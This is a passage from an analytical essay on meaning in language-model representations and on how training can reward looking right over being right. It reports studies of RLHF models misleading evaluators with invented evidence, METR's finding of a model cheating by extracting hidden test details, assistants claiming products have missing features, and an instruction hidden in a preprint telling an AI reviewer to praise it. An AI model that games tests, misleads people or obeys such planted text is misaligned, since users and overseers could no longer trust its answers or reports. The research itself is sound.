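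The frog's case is similar. Its state triggers a snap of the tongue, which has helped frogs only when it put food in their stomachs. On Millikan's account, the state therefore represents food, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet misrepresents the pellet as food. Jerry Fodor objected that this history doesn't determine whether the state represents food, flies or small dark moving things, because where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly and nearly every fly was food. Millikan replied that catching these things kept frogs alive because they were food. That explanation seems right, though one may still wonder whether anything in the frog's brain is specifically about food.

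The other standard objection is Swampman, from a 1987 story by Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of him, which walks home and chats to his friends. The copy has no history of selection, so on Millikan's account nothing in its head represents anything. Millikan accepts this conclusion, but many people find it hard to believe that the copy isn't thinking about the door it has just opened. Success semantics doesn't have this consequence, because on Whyte's account content depends on how the copy's states would combine to produce action now.

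### Which training could make a state about Chad

Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything in themselves. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, who only gets from one string of characters to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about the vectors in language models and answer it with a theory in Millikan's tradition. They distinguish five things that people call "grounding", such as linking words to sensory images, to other words or to a database. Only one of them, *referential grounding*, connects a representation to the thing it represents. Linking "dog" to a stored picture of a dog doesn't explain what makes the picture about dogs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant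 notion but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and training must have selected it because it carries that information. Language models can fairly easily meet the first condition through the people who wrote the training text.

Selection is harder, because pretraining rewards only correct predictions of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is therefore about post-training. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to reduce this penalty for each pair:

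L = −ln σ( β [ ln( P(a|x) / P₀(a|x) ) − ln( P(b|x) / P₀(b|x) ) ] )

Here *x* is the prompt, *a* the preferred answer and *b* the rejected one. *P* is the probability the model now gives an answer, *P₀* is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant that affects how far the model may move from its starting point. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty falls when the model makes *a* more probable relative to *b* than it was at the start. If *a* names the right capital and *b* the wrong one, training tends to strengthen states that help the model tell them apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking the world. The model can still make mistakes, just as beavers can raise false alarms.

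The formula contains no term for Chad. Chad makes a difference only because this example stipulates that the judges prefer accurate answers. The function would also extend only to subjects where accuracy affected the judges' choices, as Coelho Mollo and Millière accept.

Jumbly Grindrod objects that models are already impressive before post-training, so it would be odd if this relatively marginal procedure made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is separate from representing something, since quite simple animals have states that represent. The reply is fair, but post-training mostly adjusts a network that already exists. If pretraining built the state that distinguishes capitals, and post-training kept it because it led to accurate answers, then post-training selected that state only if being kept counts as being selected.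 Biologists often do count it. For example, natural selection maintains eyes in fish that live in the light, while fish in dark caves tend to lose theirs.

They argue more tentatively that pretraining could sometimes be enough, because the pressure to compress can favour states that track the facts behind many different sentences. The argument is strongest when the text contains no errors. When many writers repeat a mistake, selection would favour a state that represents what writers tend to claim, which is usually but not always true.

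Adding images or a robot body doesn't automatically connect a model's inner states to the world. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions, receives images as well as text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that it has referential grounding, because it is trained only on the matching task. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot to carry out. Developers didn't train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. A body does matter when developers train a single model to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve some goal. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics as a recent example, where training keeps at least some states because they help the robot change the world in the intended way.

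The theory faces its own version of the Swampman case. Suppose someone fills an untrained network with random weights that happen to match those of a fully trained chatbot. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the copy's states represent nothing until it gets some training of its own, although even a little would start to give them functions. The two networks would give the same answers about Chad, and an engineer inspecting them would find no difference. Anyone who wants to know what a model's states are doing now may reasonably think that its history is only a clue. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply that without the history there is no objective basis for counting some of the copy's answers as errors. Whyte could offer a different basis, but only if the copy had desires or something similar.

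### Looking inside with a probe

These theories make claims about inner states, so it would help to find some. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activity while leaving the model itself alone. To look for information about whether a statement is true, they collect statements with known answers, run each through the model, and record the vector *x* at some layer. They then choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

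p = σ(w · x + b)

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Finally, they test the probe on statements that they didn't use to train it.

A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information about truth, or about something that correlates with truth in the test statements. It doesn't show that the model uses this information. A complicated probe might also compute much of the answer itself, from a vector that contains only the information needed to work it out.

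Researchers can test whether a model uses an inner state by *intervening*, which means changing the state and seeing what the model does. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammar. Suppose a probe can tell from a model's activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If erasing this information makes the model produce verbs that don't agree with their subjects, the model was relying on the information. The method can also provide evidence of misrepresentation. Suppose the subject is singular, but the model produces a plural verb and the probe reads its inner state as "plural". If shifting the state to "singular" corrects the verb, it is reasonable to think the model made the error because it misrepresented the number. But we still need a theory of content to justify calling the state incorrect.

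### A board in the network

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games that a computer had generated by choosing legal moves at random. The network received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules.

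After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01 per cent of the time. It couldn't have been looking up memorised games, because a version trained without the games that start with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on those games. Probes trained to read off whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about roughly 26 per cent when the network had random weights, so most of the information came from what the network had learned.

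Li and colleagues also altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed one disc as having changed colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, for which the network could not have learned the right predictions from any transcript.

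These probes were small neural networks. Simple linear probes, like the one in the formula above, did badly. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work well if researchers label the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". This is a small example of a possibility Coelho Mollo and Millière raise, that a model's states may have contents that don't match the concepts people use. Here the mismatch was easy to fix, because the two labelings contain the same information once we know whose turn it is.

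Later evidence is mixed. Millière and Buckner report that Othello-GPT seems to rely on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent procedure for working out the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. However, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello model further to reconstruct whole boards. It often got discs wrong, but in ways that left the legal next moves the same.

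This is Fodor's problem about the frog again. Training rewarded the network for predicting legal moves, so it did not reward distinguishing two boards that allow the same moves. The network's states may represent the discs, but only as accurately as the task required. Or they may represent which moves are legal, and resemble a picture of the board because the discs determine the legal moves. Li's interventions favour the first reading and the errors Vafa found favour the second, and a history of selection doesn't obviously decide between them.

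Othello is also an easier case for the model than geography. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from the list of moves alone, and the generated games contain no mistakes. There was no physical board for the moves to describe. So the experiment shows that predicting sequences can produce states that track something hidden behind the sequences. It doesn't show whether ordinary pretraining produces states that track capitals rather than what people write about them.

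### Probes for truth

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell looked for signs in language models' internal states that a statement is true. They wrote true and false statements about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, then trained a probe on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. The probe averaged 71 per cent accuracy for one model and 83 per cent for another, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

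Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes like this on negated statements, such as "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". According to Millière and Buckner, probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on their negations. A probe that has learned how well "Canberra" and "Australia" go together will accept both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that such a probe may have learned something like "is a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia". They concluded only that these methods hadn't found beliefs in language models, not that the models have none.

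Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation of why negation causes trouble. They found that a statement's vector is approximately

x ≈ m + t·g + t·s·d

where *m* is an average, *t* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *s* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector *g* is a direction that separates true from false in general, and *d* is one that reverses under negation. In affirmative statements, truth therefore lies along *g* + *d*, and in negated ones along *g* − *d*. When a probe that has learned the affirmative direction meets negated statements, its power to separate true from false depends on

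(g + d) · (g − d) = |g|² − |d|²

If *d* is longer than *g*, this is negative, and the probe gets negated statements systematically wrong. Bürger and colleagues isolated *g* by training on both affirmative and negated statements, and reached 94 per cent accuracy. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Yuntai Bao and colleagues (2025) found that not every model has a consistent truth direction, but more capable models tend to have a clearer one, especially under negation.

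The failure on negations now looks partly like a fault in how researchers trained the probes. But a better probe doesn't resolve Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper worry, because it could still be detecting whether most people would accept a statement instead of whether the statement is true. Popular acceptance also reverses under negation, and it matches the truth on nearly every statement about animals and cities.

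### Four standards for a belief

Partly for this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed that an inner state should meet several conditions before we treat it as something like a belief:

- *Accuracy*: it generally tracks the truth, at least on matters where we'd expect the model to be well informed.
- *Coherence*: it fits together logically, so that a model doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true.
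- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in producing its output.

Each condition is easy to satisfy without the others. For example, coherence requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, but a model might well track the probabilities that a typical encyclopedia editor would assign, which also add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures inside a model to be roughly coherent, so they use accuracy and use to narrow down the candidates. Uniformity comes in degrees, and it matters because a probe that works only on statements about cities can't be used to find out what a model believes about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that, on many accounts, belief requires no inner representation.

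The evidence meets these standards unevenly. In the experiment by Marks and Tegmark that Williams and Bayne cite, shifting a model's activity made it treat false statements as true, which supports use. The results on negation, which bear on coherence, vary between models. Millière and Buckner report Herrmann and Levinstein's verdict that current methods don't fully meet the standards. The four conditions also leave out function. A state that tracked expert opinion could satisfy all of them wherever the experts are right, and Millikan would still want to know whether training had selected it to track the facts or the experts' opinion.

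### When the input contradicts the model

If a model had something like beliefs, we might expect them to interfere when it has to write a claim that contradicts them. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They took facts about local Czech and Slovak matters from a Wikipedia-based question set, then made a counterfactual version by swapping names, dates and places, and a third version with invented names. The models turned each set of facts into ordinary sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, and another model, Kimi K3, rated how faithful the sentences were to the input from 1 to 5.

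Counterfactual inputs lowered Kimi's average rating by only 0.049. Another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, gave a drop of 0.177, but its ratings agreed much less well with those of human raters. Even Kimi's drop may not be real, because relative to human ratings, Kimi's ratings were more than 0.049 higher for factual inputs than for counterfactual ones.

The researchers measured what the models "believed" by asking them to classify each input as factual, counterfactual or fictional, not by probing their inner states. The smallest models were close to guessing, and the best was right 54 per cent of the time, so the models often had no settled view for the input to contradict. Sorting the results by each model's own classification didn't produce a consistent pattern. Among medium-sized models, sentences based on inputs the model had classified as counterfactual were slightly more faithful than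 the rest.

Copying a false statement on request does not show whether the models have beliefs. A historian who knows the date of a battle can copy out a sentence with the wrong date if asked, and a photocopier can do so without knowing anything. In one of the rare failures to copy, the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct date, 1620, despite instructions to keep every value as given. It must have stored and used something that connects the battle with 1620. But the two appear together so often in print that a state about the words, rather than the battle, would have been enough to produce the correction.

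## How training can reward looking right over being right

Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that post-training could connect a model's inner states to the world, but they imagined judges who always prefer the more accurate answer. Real judges are often in a hurry, may know little about the subject, and sometimes prefer the wrong answer. Training can favour one answer over another only if the difference between them affects the judge's verdict. If a wrong answer gets the same rating as a right one, training strengthens whatever produced the wrong answer just as much.

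Natural selection has the same limitation. Stick insects look like twigs because birds ate more of the ones that didn't. The insects resemble twigs in roughly the ways a bird can see, but not in what they are made of.

### Two systems and one grader

Suppose a company is choosing between two chatbots that answer geography questions. A grader with no atlas reads their answers and accepts the ones that seem right.

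| | Plain system | Polished system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 80% | 50% |
| Right answers that the grader accepts | 85% | 98% |
| Wrong answers that the grader accepts | 40% | 70% |
| All answers that the grader accepts | 76% | 84% |

If *c* is the share of answers that are right, and the grader accepts a share *a* of the right ones and *w* of the wrong ones, the overall acceptance rate is

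A = ca + (1 − c)w

The grader accepts 76 per cent of the plain system's answers (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.40) and 84 per cent of the polished system's (0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.70). The company therefore picks the polished system, although it is wrong half the time. About 42 per cent of the polished answers that the grader accepted are wrong, compared with about 11 per cent of the plain ones.

If nothing else changes, the two systems tie when the grader accepts 54 per cent of the polished system's wrong answers, and the order reverses below that. The acceptance rates would reflect the real difference in accuracy only if the grader accepted considerably fewer of those wrong answers.

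Training on the grader's verdicts would reward a system for replacing a wrong answer with a right one, because this raises the answer's chance of acceptance by *a* − *w*. That difference is 45 percentage points for the plain system but only 28 for the polished one. The more convincing the wrong answers become, the less a system gains by correcting them. But it gains something as long as *a* is larger than *w*, so training with a fallible grader can still improve accuracy. Whether the model mainly becomes more correct or more convincing depends largely on which is easier for it to learn.

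### Copying ChatGPT's style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found a case in which graders missed a large difference in accuracy. They tested whether a cheap model could match ChatGPT by copying it. They took base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights and trained them further on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

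On tests with answer keys, covering exam questions, facts from Wikipedia and programming, the copies did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations didn't help. In one example, a user asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. Both ChatGPT and the copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the copy's was completely wrong.

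A model can learn more than style by copying. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers resembling those in the Wikipedia test, its accuracy rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. Copying ChatGPT's conversations probably teaches style more readily than facts because every conversation shows how ChatGPT writes, but very few mention any particular fact.

The experiment shows what graders can miss, but the crowd workers' verdicts weren't used to train the copies, so it doesn't show what happens when a model learns from such verdicts.

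### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common kind of post-training. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's ratings, then adjust the language model so its answers score well with the reward model.

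In one task, a small language model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They then gave 35 new evaluators three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The evaluators had the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, so they would have had to read about 1,250 words a minute to finish it.

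In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers had noticed that people checking programs usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they trained the model to pass the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training | Change in overall approval |
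|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators made the wrong decision 58.5 per cent of the time after training, up from 42.9 per cent. This was worse than chance. They weren't careless, since they earned more for correct decisions and spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as they had before.

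Their comments help explain what changed. The original question-answering model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, and it often made up irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, which included some statistics, was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

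Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, and the evaluators weren't the people whose ratings had trained the reward models. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

The models were small by current standards, and evaluators with much more time would presumably have caught more mistakes. But developers who collect ratings in bulk usually can't give evaluators that much time for each answer.

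### When guessing pays

A perfect answer key would remove this problem, because the grader would accept every right answer and no wrong ones. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that even a perfect key can reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

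Part of their explanation concerns pretraining. A network can't compress birthdays the way it can compress multiplication, because there is no pattern to find. Suppose we use a base model to sort an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that when the model writes statements of its own, its error rate is at least

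2m − V/E − δ

Here *m* is how often the model misclassifies statements, and *V* is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each probability is below 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and *m* is ½. By the formula, the model will be wrong at least 363 times in 364, which is about what we'd expect from guessing. The researchers also show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

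A model could avoid these errors by printing "I don't know", and post-training could teach it to. However, most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading instructions could still favour a fair answer with some invented facts over "I don't know".

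Right-or-wrong scoring also ignores whether a model states an answer as fact or offers it as a guess. The answer "30 September" gets the same mark either way, so the score doesn't reward distinguishing the two. A reader needs that distinction to decide whether to rely on the date.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

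p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 60 per cent confident has an expected loss of three points if it answers, and does better to say that it doesn't know.

The argument about scoring is sound but limited. A benchmark usually tests a finished model, so it affects training only if developers choose methods that improve its score. They plausibly do, since they compete on these scores, but Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment in which changing the scoring made a model guess less.

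### Language models as judges

Four of the ten benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and Kalai and colleagues warn that such a grader may sometimes accept a bluff. Many automatic graders learned from human ratings, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tend to approve of assertive, flattering or long answers even when the answers are flawed. A reward model that learns from such ratings can pick up the same preferences. In one study that Wen and colleagues mention, training against a reward model based on votes from a question-and-answer website made a language model's answers longer and worse.

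Gudibande and colleagues used both crowd workers and GPT-4 as judges, and both often rated the copies as highly as ChatGPT. Their agreement offers little reassurance, because both seem to have missed the same weaknesses in the copies.

More recent judges show signs of similar problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have given the content of Anand and colleagues' altered texts lower marks because of their style, since the few people who compared them found no loss of relevance. Kochelka and colleagues used Kimi K3 to judge only faithfulness, but it seems to have slightly favoured true inputs.

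### Cheating on METR's tasks

A system can pass programming tests by finding out what they check, although programming seems better suited to automatic grading because a program either passes its tests or fails them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

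METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

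The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The highest figure is far beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure. OpenAI had the right to review the post, though METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions.

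These results don't show why the model cheats. One possible explanation is that training rewarded passing tests by any means, but METR thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

If developers responded by penalising every attempt to cheat that they caught, they would discourage cheating but also favour the kinds they didn't catch. For this reason, METR says it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these faults. It was reassured that OpenAI had refrained from training against the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, because such training could teach a model to leave its plans out of the text.

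### Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense

Some philosophers think we can describe chatbots' faults without deciding what any particular grader missed. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) object to calling a chatbot's falsehoods lies or hallucinations because both words imply some concern with the truth. They prefer "bullshit", in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it in a 1986 essay.

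An estate agent might tell every buyer that a street is quiet at night, though she has never been there after dark. She isn't lying, because she doesn't believe the street is noisy, but she doesn't care whether it is. Her statement may even be true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about the article, quotes Frankfurt's explanation of what makes such talk dishonest. The bullshitter needn't deceive anyone about the facts or his beliefs, but "what he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The estate agent lets buyers think she is informing them, when she is only trying to sell a house.

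Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. *Soft* bullshit is speech or text produced without concern for its truth. *Hard* bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, because its designers built it to produce text that looks like statements of fact and it can't care whether they are true. They suggest more tentatively that it also produces hard bullshit, because if its design gives it intentions, then it is trying to give a false impression of concern for truth.

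Soft bullshit is rather a broad category. A photocopier has no concern for truth either, but a photocopied page of an atlas isn't bullshit. Hicks and colleagues could reply that the page inherits the concern of the people who made the atlas, but then a chatbot's answer might inherit something from the people who wrote its training text. The part of the argument they are confident about also leaves out a feature Frankfurt considered necessary, the attempt to deceive us about what the speaker is doing.

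*ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024) says that the primary goal of a language model, if it has one, is to produce human-like text, which it does by estimating the next word. This describes pretraining fairly well but leaves out post-training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a language model as a "politeness engine" that sounds sincere without being constrained by truth. This better fits Wen and colleagues' finding that training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators but no better at the task. However, a liar in Frankfurt's sense would have to know the truth and avoid saying it.

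The charge of indifference to truth also doesn't cover everything chatbots write. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, point out that we don't expect apologies to track the truth the way assertions do, so indifference to truth can't be what is wrong with them. When ChatGPT apologised to Guinzburg for an essay it hadn't opened, the trouble was partly that it falsely implied it had read others. But even an accurate apology would have been hollow if nobody was sorry. Magnus and colleagues think an apology needs an agent who can take responsibility and try to do better, and that a chatbot isn't one.

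### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth. They compare what a model claims with what it "believes", which they estimate by giving it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability *p* that it gives to the statement being true. Their Bullshit Index is

B = 1 − |r|

r = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average of *p* for the statements the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. The correlation *r* is close to 1 if the model claims what it believes and close to −1 if it consistently claims the opposite, so honest models and liars both have an index near 0. If a model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs, the index is near 1. This matches Frankfurt's view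 that a liar, unlike a bullshitter, has to pay attention to the truth.

Liang and colleagues used the index on models that played shopping assistants. In each scenario, a customer wanted a certain feature, and the assistant's information about the cheapest product said that it had the feature, said that it lacked it or didn't say. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. For one of them, Llama-3-8b, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

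| What the assistant's information said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. More than 80 per cent of replies now got the top satisfaction rating, although customers who heard true but misleading statements tended to make worse purchases. Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the models less committed to reporting the product information they had, rather than confusing them about it.

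The index can mislead when a model's beliefs and claims hardly vary, which doesn't matter much in this experiment but could matter elsewhere. If every product in a shop had every feature, an honest assistant would always say yes, and a few random slips could bring the correlation between its beliefs and claims close to zero and the index close to 1. A high index is therefore evidence of indifference only if the test includes plenty of statements that the model takes to be false.

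It is also doubtful that the multiple-choice probability measures a belief. It comes from another of the model's outputs, and by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards we would want to know much more about the state behind it. The mismatch is still informative because a system that gives one answer in a quiz and another to a customer isn't simply mistaken about the product.

Liang and colleagues also used a language model as a judge to count four kinds of misleading language, including vague phrases like "studies suggest" and claims without evidence. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, each kind became about 8 to 10 percentage points more common after RLHF, a much smaller rise than in the shopping task. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but the raters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale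 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Training on checked answers

The shopping assistants learned to please customers, so it isn't surprising that they became less truthful. Training is harder to call indifferent to truth when developers reward only answers they have checked. If the estate agent's firm paid her commission only when the buyer agreed, a month later, that the street was quiet, she might still care only about the money, but she would have to find out which streets were quiet. Her claims to buyers would then depend on the facts, and Frankfurt's description would no longer fit her very well.

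Wen and colleagues retrained their models, this time rewarding them for choosing the right answer in the question task and for writing programs that passed every test in the programming task. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. So the tendency to mislead seems to have come mainly from what the original rewards measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

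The arguments that came with the answers were generally unconvincing, and often left the evaluators unsure which answer was right. The reward had depended only on the choice, so training had not selected for good arguments, or even honest ones. A chatbot's final answer could therefore depend closely on the facts while the reasons it gave were bullshit.

Hicks and colleagues could reply that a model trained this way still has no concern for truth, because it doesn't care about anything. That may be right, but a thermometer doesn't care about the temperature either, and we don't think less of its readings. The complaint about the estate agent was more serious because she would have said the same thing if the street had been noisy. Whether a chatbot would also say the same thing regardless of the facts depends on how its developers trained it and on the subject.

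Checking is harder outside mathematics, programming and geography. A developer can look up the capital of Chad, but can't run a clinical trial to check each answer about zinc lozenges. The grader might compare the answer with published trials, but that check is only as reliable as the trials and the grader's reading of them. A grader without time for that has to go by how the answer sounds, and will probably prefer one that reads like a journal article to one that admits uncertainty.

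## Tests that separate correct answers from answers that look correct

Judging a chatbot's answers by how they sound is a poor test, because a chatbot could pass with the right style and very little knowledge. A *form-only system* produces the outward marks of correct answers without whatever makes answers correct. To find out whether a system is competent, we need a test that a form-only system would probably fail.

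### What a pass is worth

Suppose that a chatbot is either competent at geography or form-only, and that we think these equally likely before we test it. If it passes, Bayes's theorem gives the new odds:

P(competent | pass) / P(form-only | pass) = [P(competent) / P(form-only)] × [P(pass | competent) / P(pass | form-only)]

If 95 per cent of competent systems pass a test, but so do 90 per cent of form-only ones, a pass makes the odds that the chatbot is competent 95 to 90, and the probability rises from 50 per cent to only 51. If 80 per cent of competent systems pass a harder test, but only 5 per cent of form-only ones do, a pass makes the odds 16 to 1, and the probability rises from 50 per cent to 94. Failing the harder test lowers the probability from 50 per cent to 17, while failing the easier one lowers it to 33.

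The pass rate of form-only systems is difficult to estimate because no company sells a chatbot described as form-only. Gudibande and colleagues' copies of ChatGPT are a useful substitute, and their high ratings suggest that form-only systems would often pass a test based on crowd workers' opinions.

Repeating a weak test makes it stronger. With pass rates of 95 and 90 per cent, ten passes in a row raise the probability of competence to 63 per cent, and 85 passes raise it to 99 per cent. But this assumes that the passes are independent, and test items are often too alike for that. The geography teacher who names each country's largest city will get the capitals of Chad, Egypt, France, Japan and Mexico right for the same bad reason. Once we have asked about Chad, we learn almost nothing from the other four questions about whether the teacher is using this rule. We would learn much more by asking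 about Turkey, whose largest city, Istanbul, is not its capital.

When test questions are very similar, a perfect score can count slightly against competence. Suppose a competent system makes independent slips on 5 per cent of questions, so it gets ten out of ten about 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that 90 per cent of form-only systems have a shortcut that happens to work for all ten questions. A perfect score then lowers the probability of competence from 50 to 40 per cent.

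Something similar can happen when AI systems check one another's work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted, then repaired after a checking tool called OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, found nothing wrong with the repaired version. OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof. This is only one case, but it is what we'd expect if the reviewers tended to miss the same errors as each other, or as the system that wrote the proof.

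### Checking something outside the text

The simplest way to stop style from affecting a test is to check something the text can't influence. A language model can easily imitate the form of a journal reference, but the form doesn't determine whether the article exists. Maxim Topaz and colleagues looked for nonexistent references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited something that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Finding that a reference exists is less informative than finding that it doesn't, because a writer can cite a real article for a claim it doesn't support.

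A check also stops being independent of the text if the text can change the checker's behaviour. Retraction Watch reports that the preprint of a biomechanics paper contained an instruction, in tiny letters that matched the colour of a graph, to give the paper a good review. Human readers would probably miss it, but a language model assessing the paper for a reviewer might follow it.

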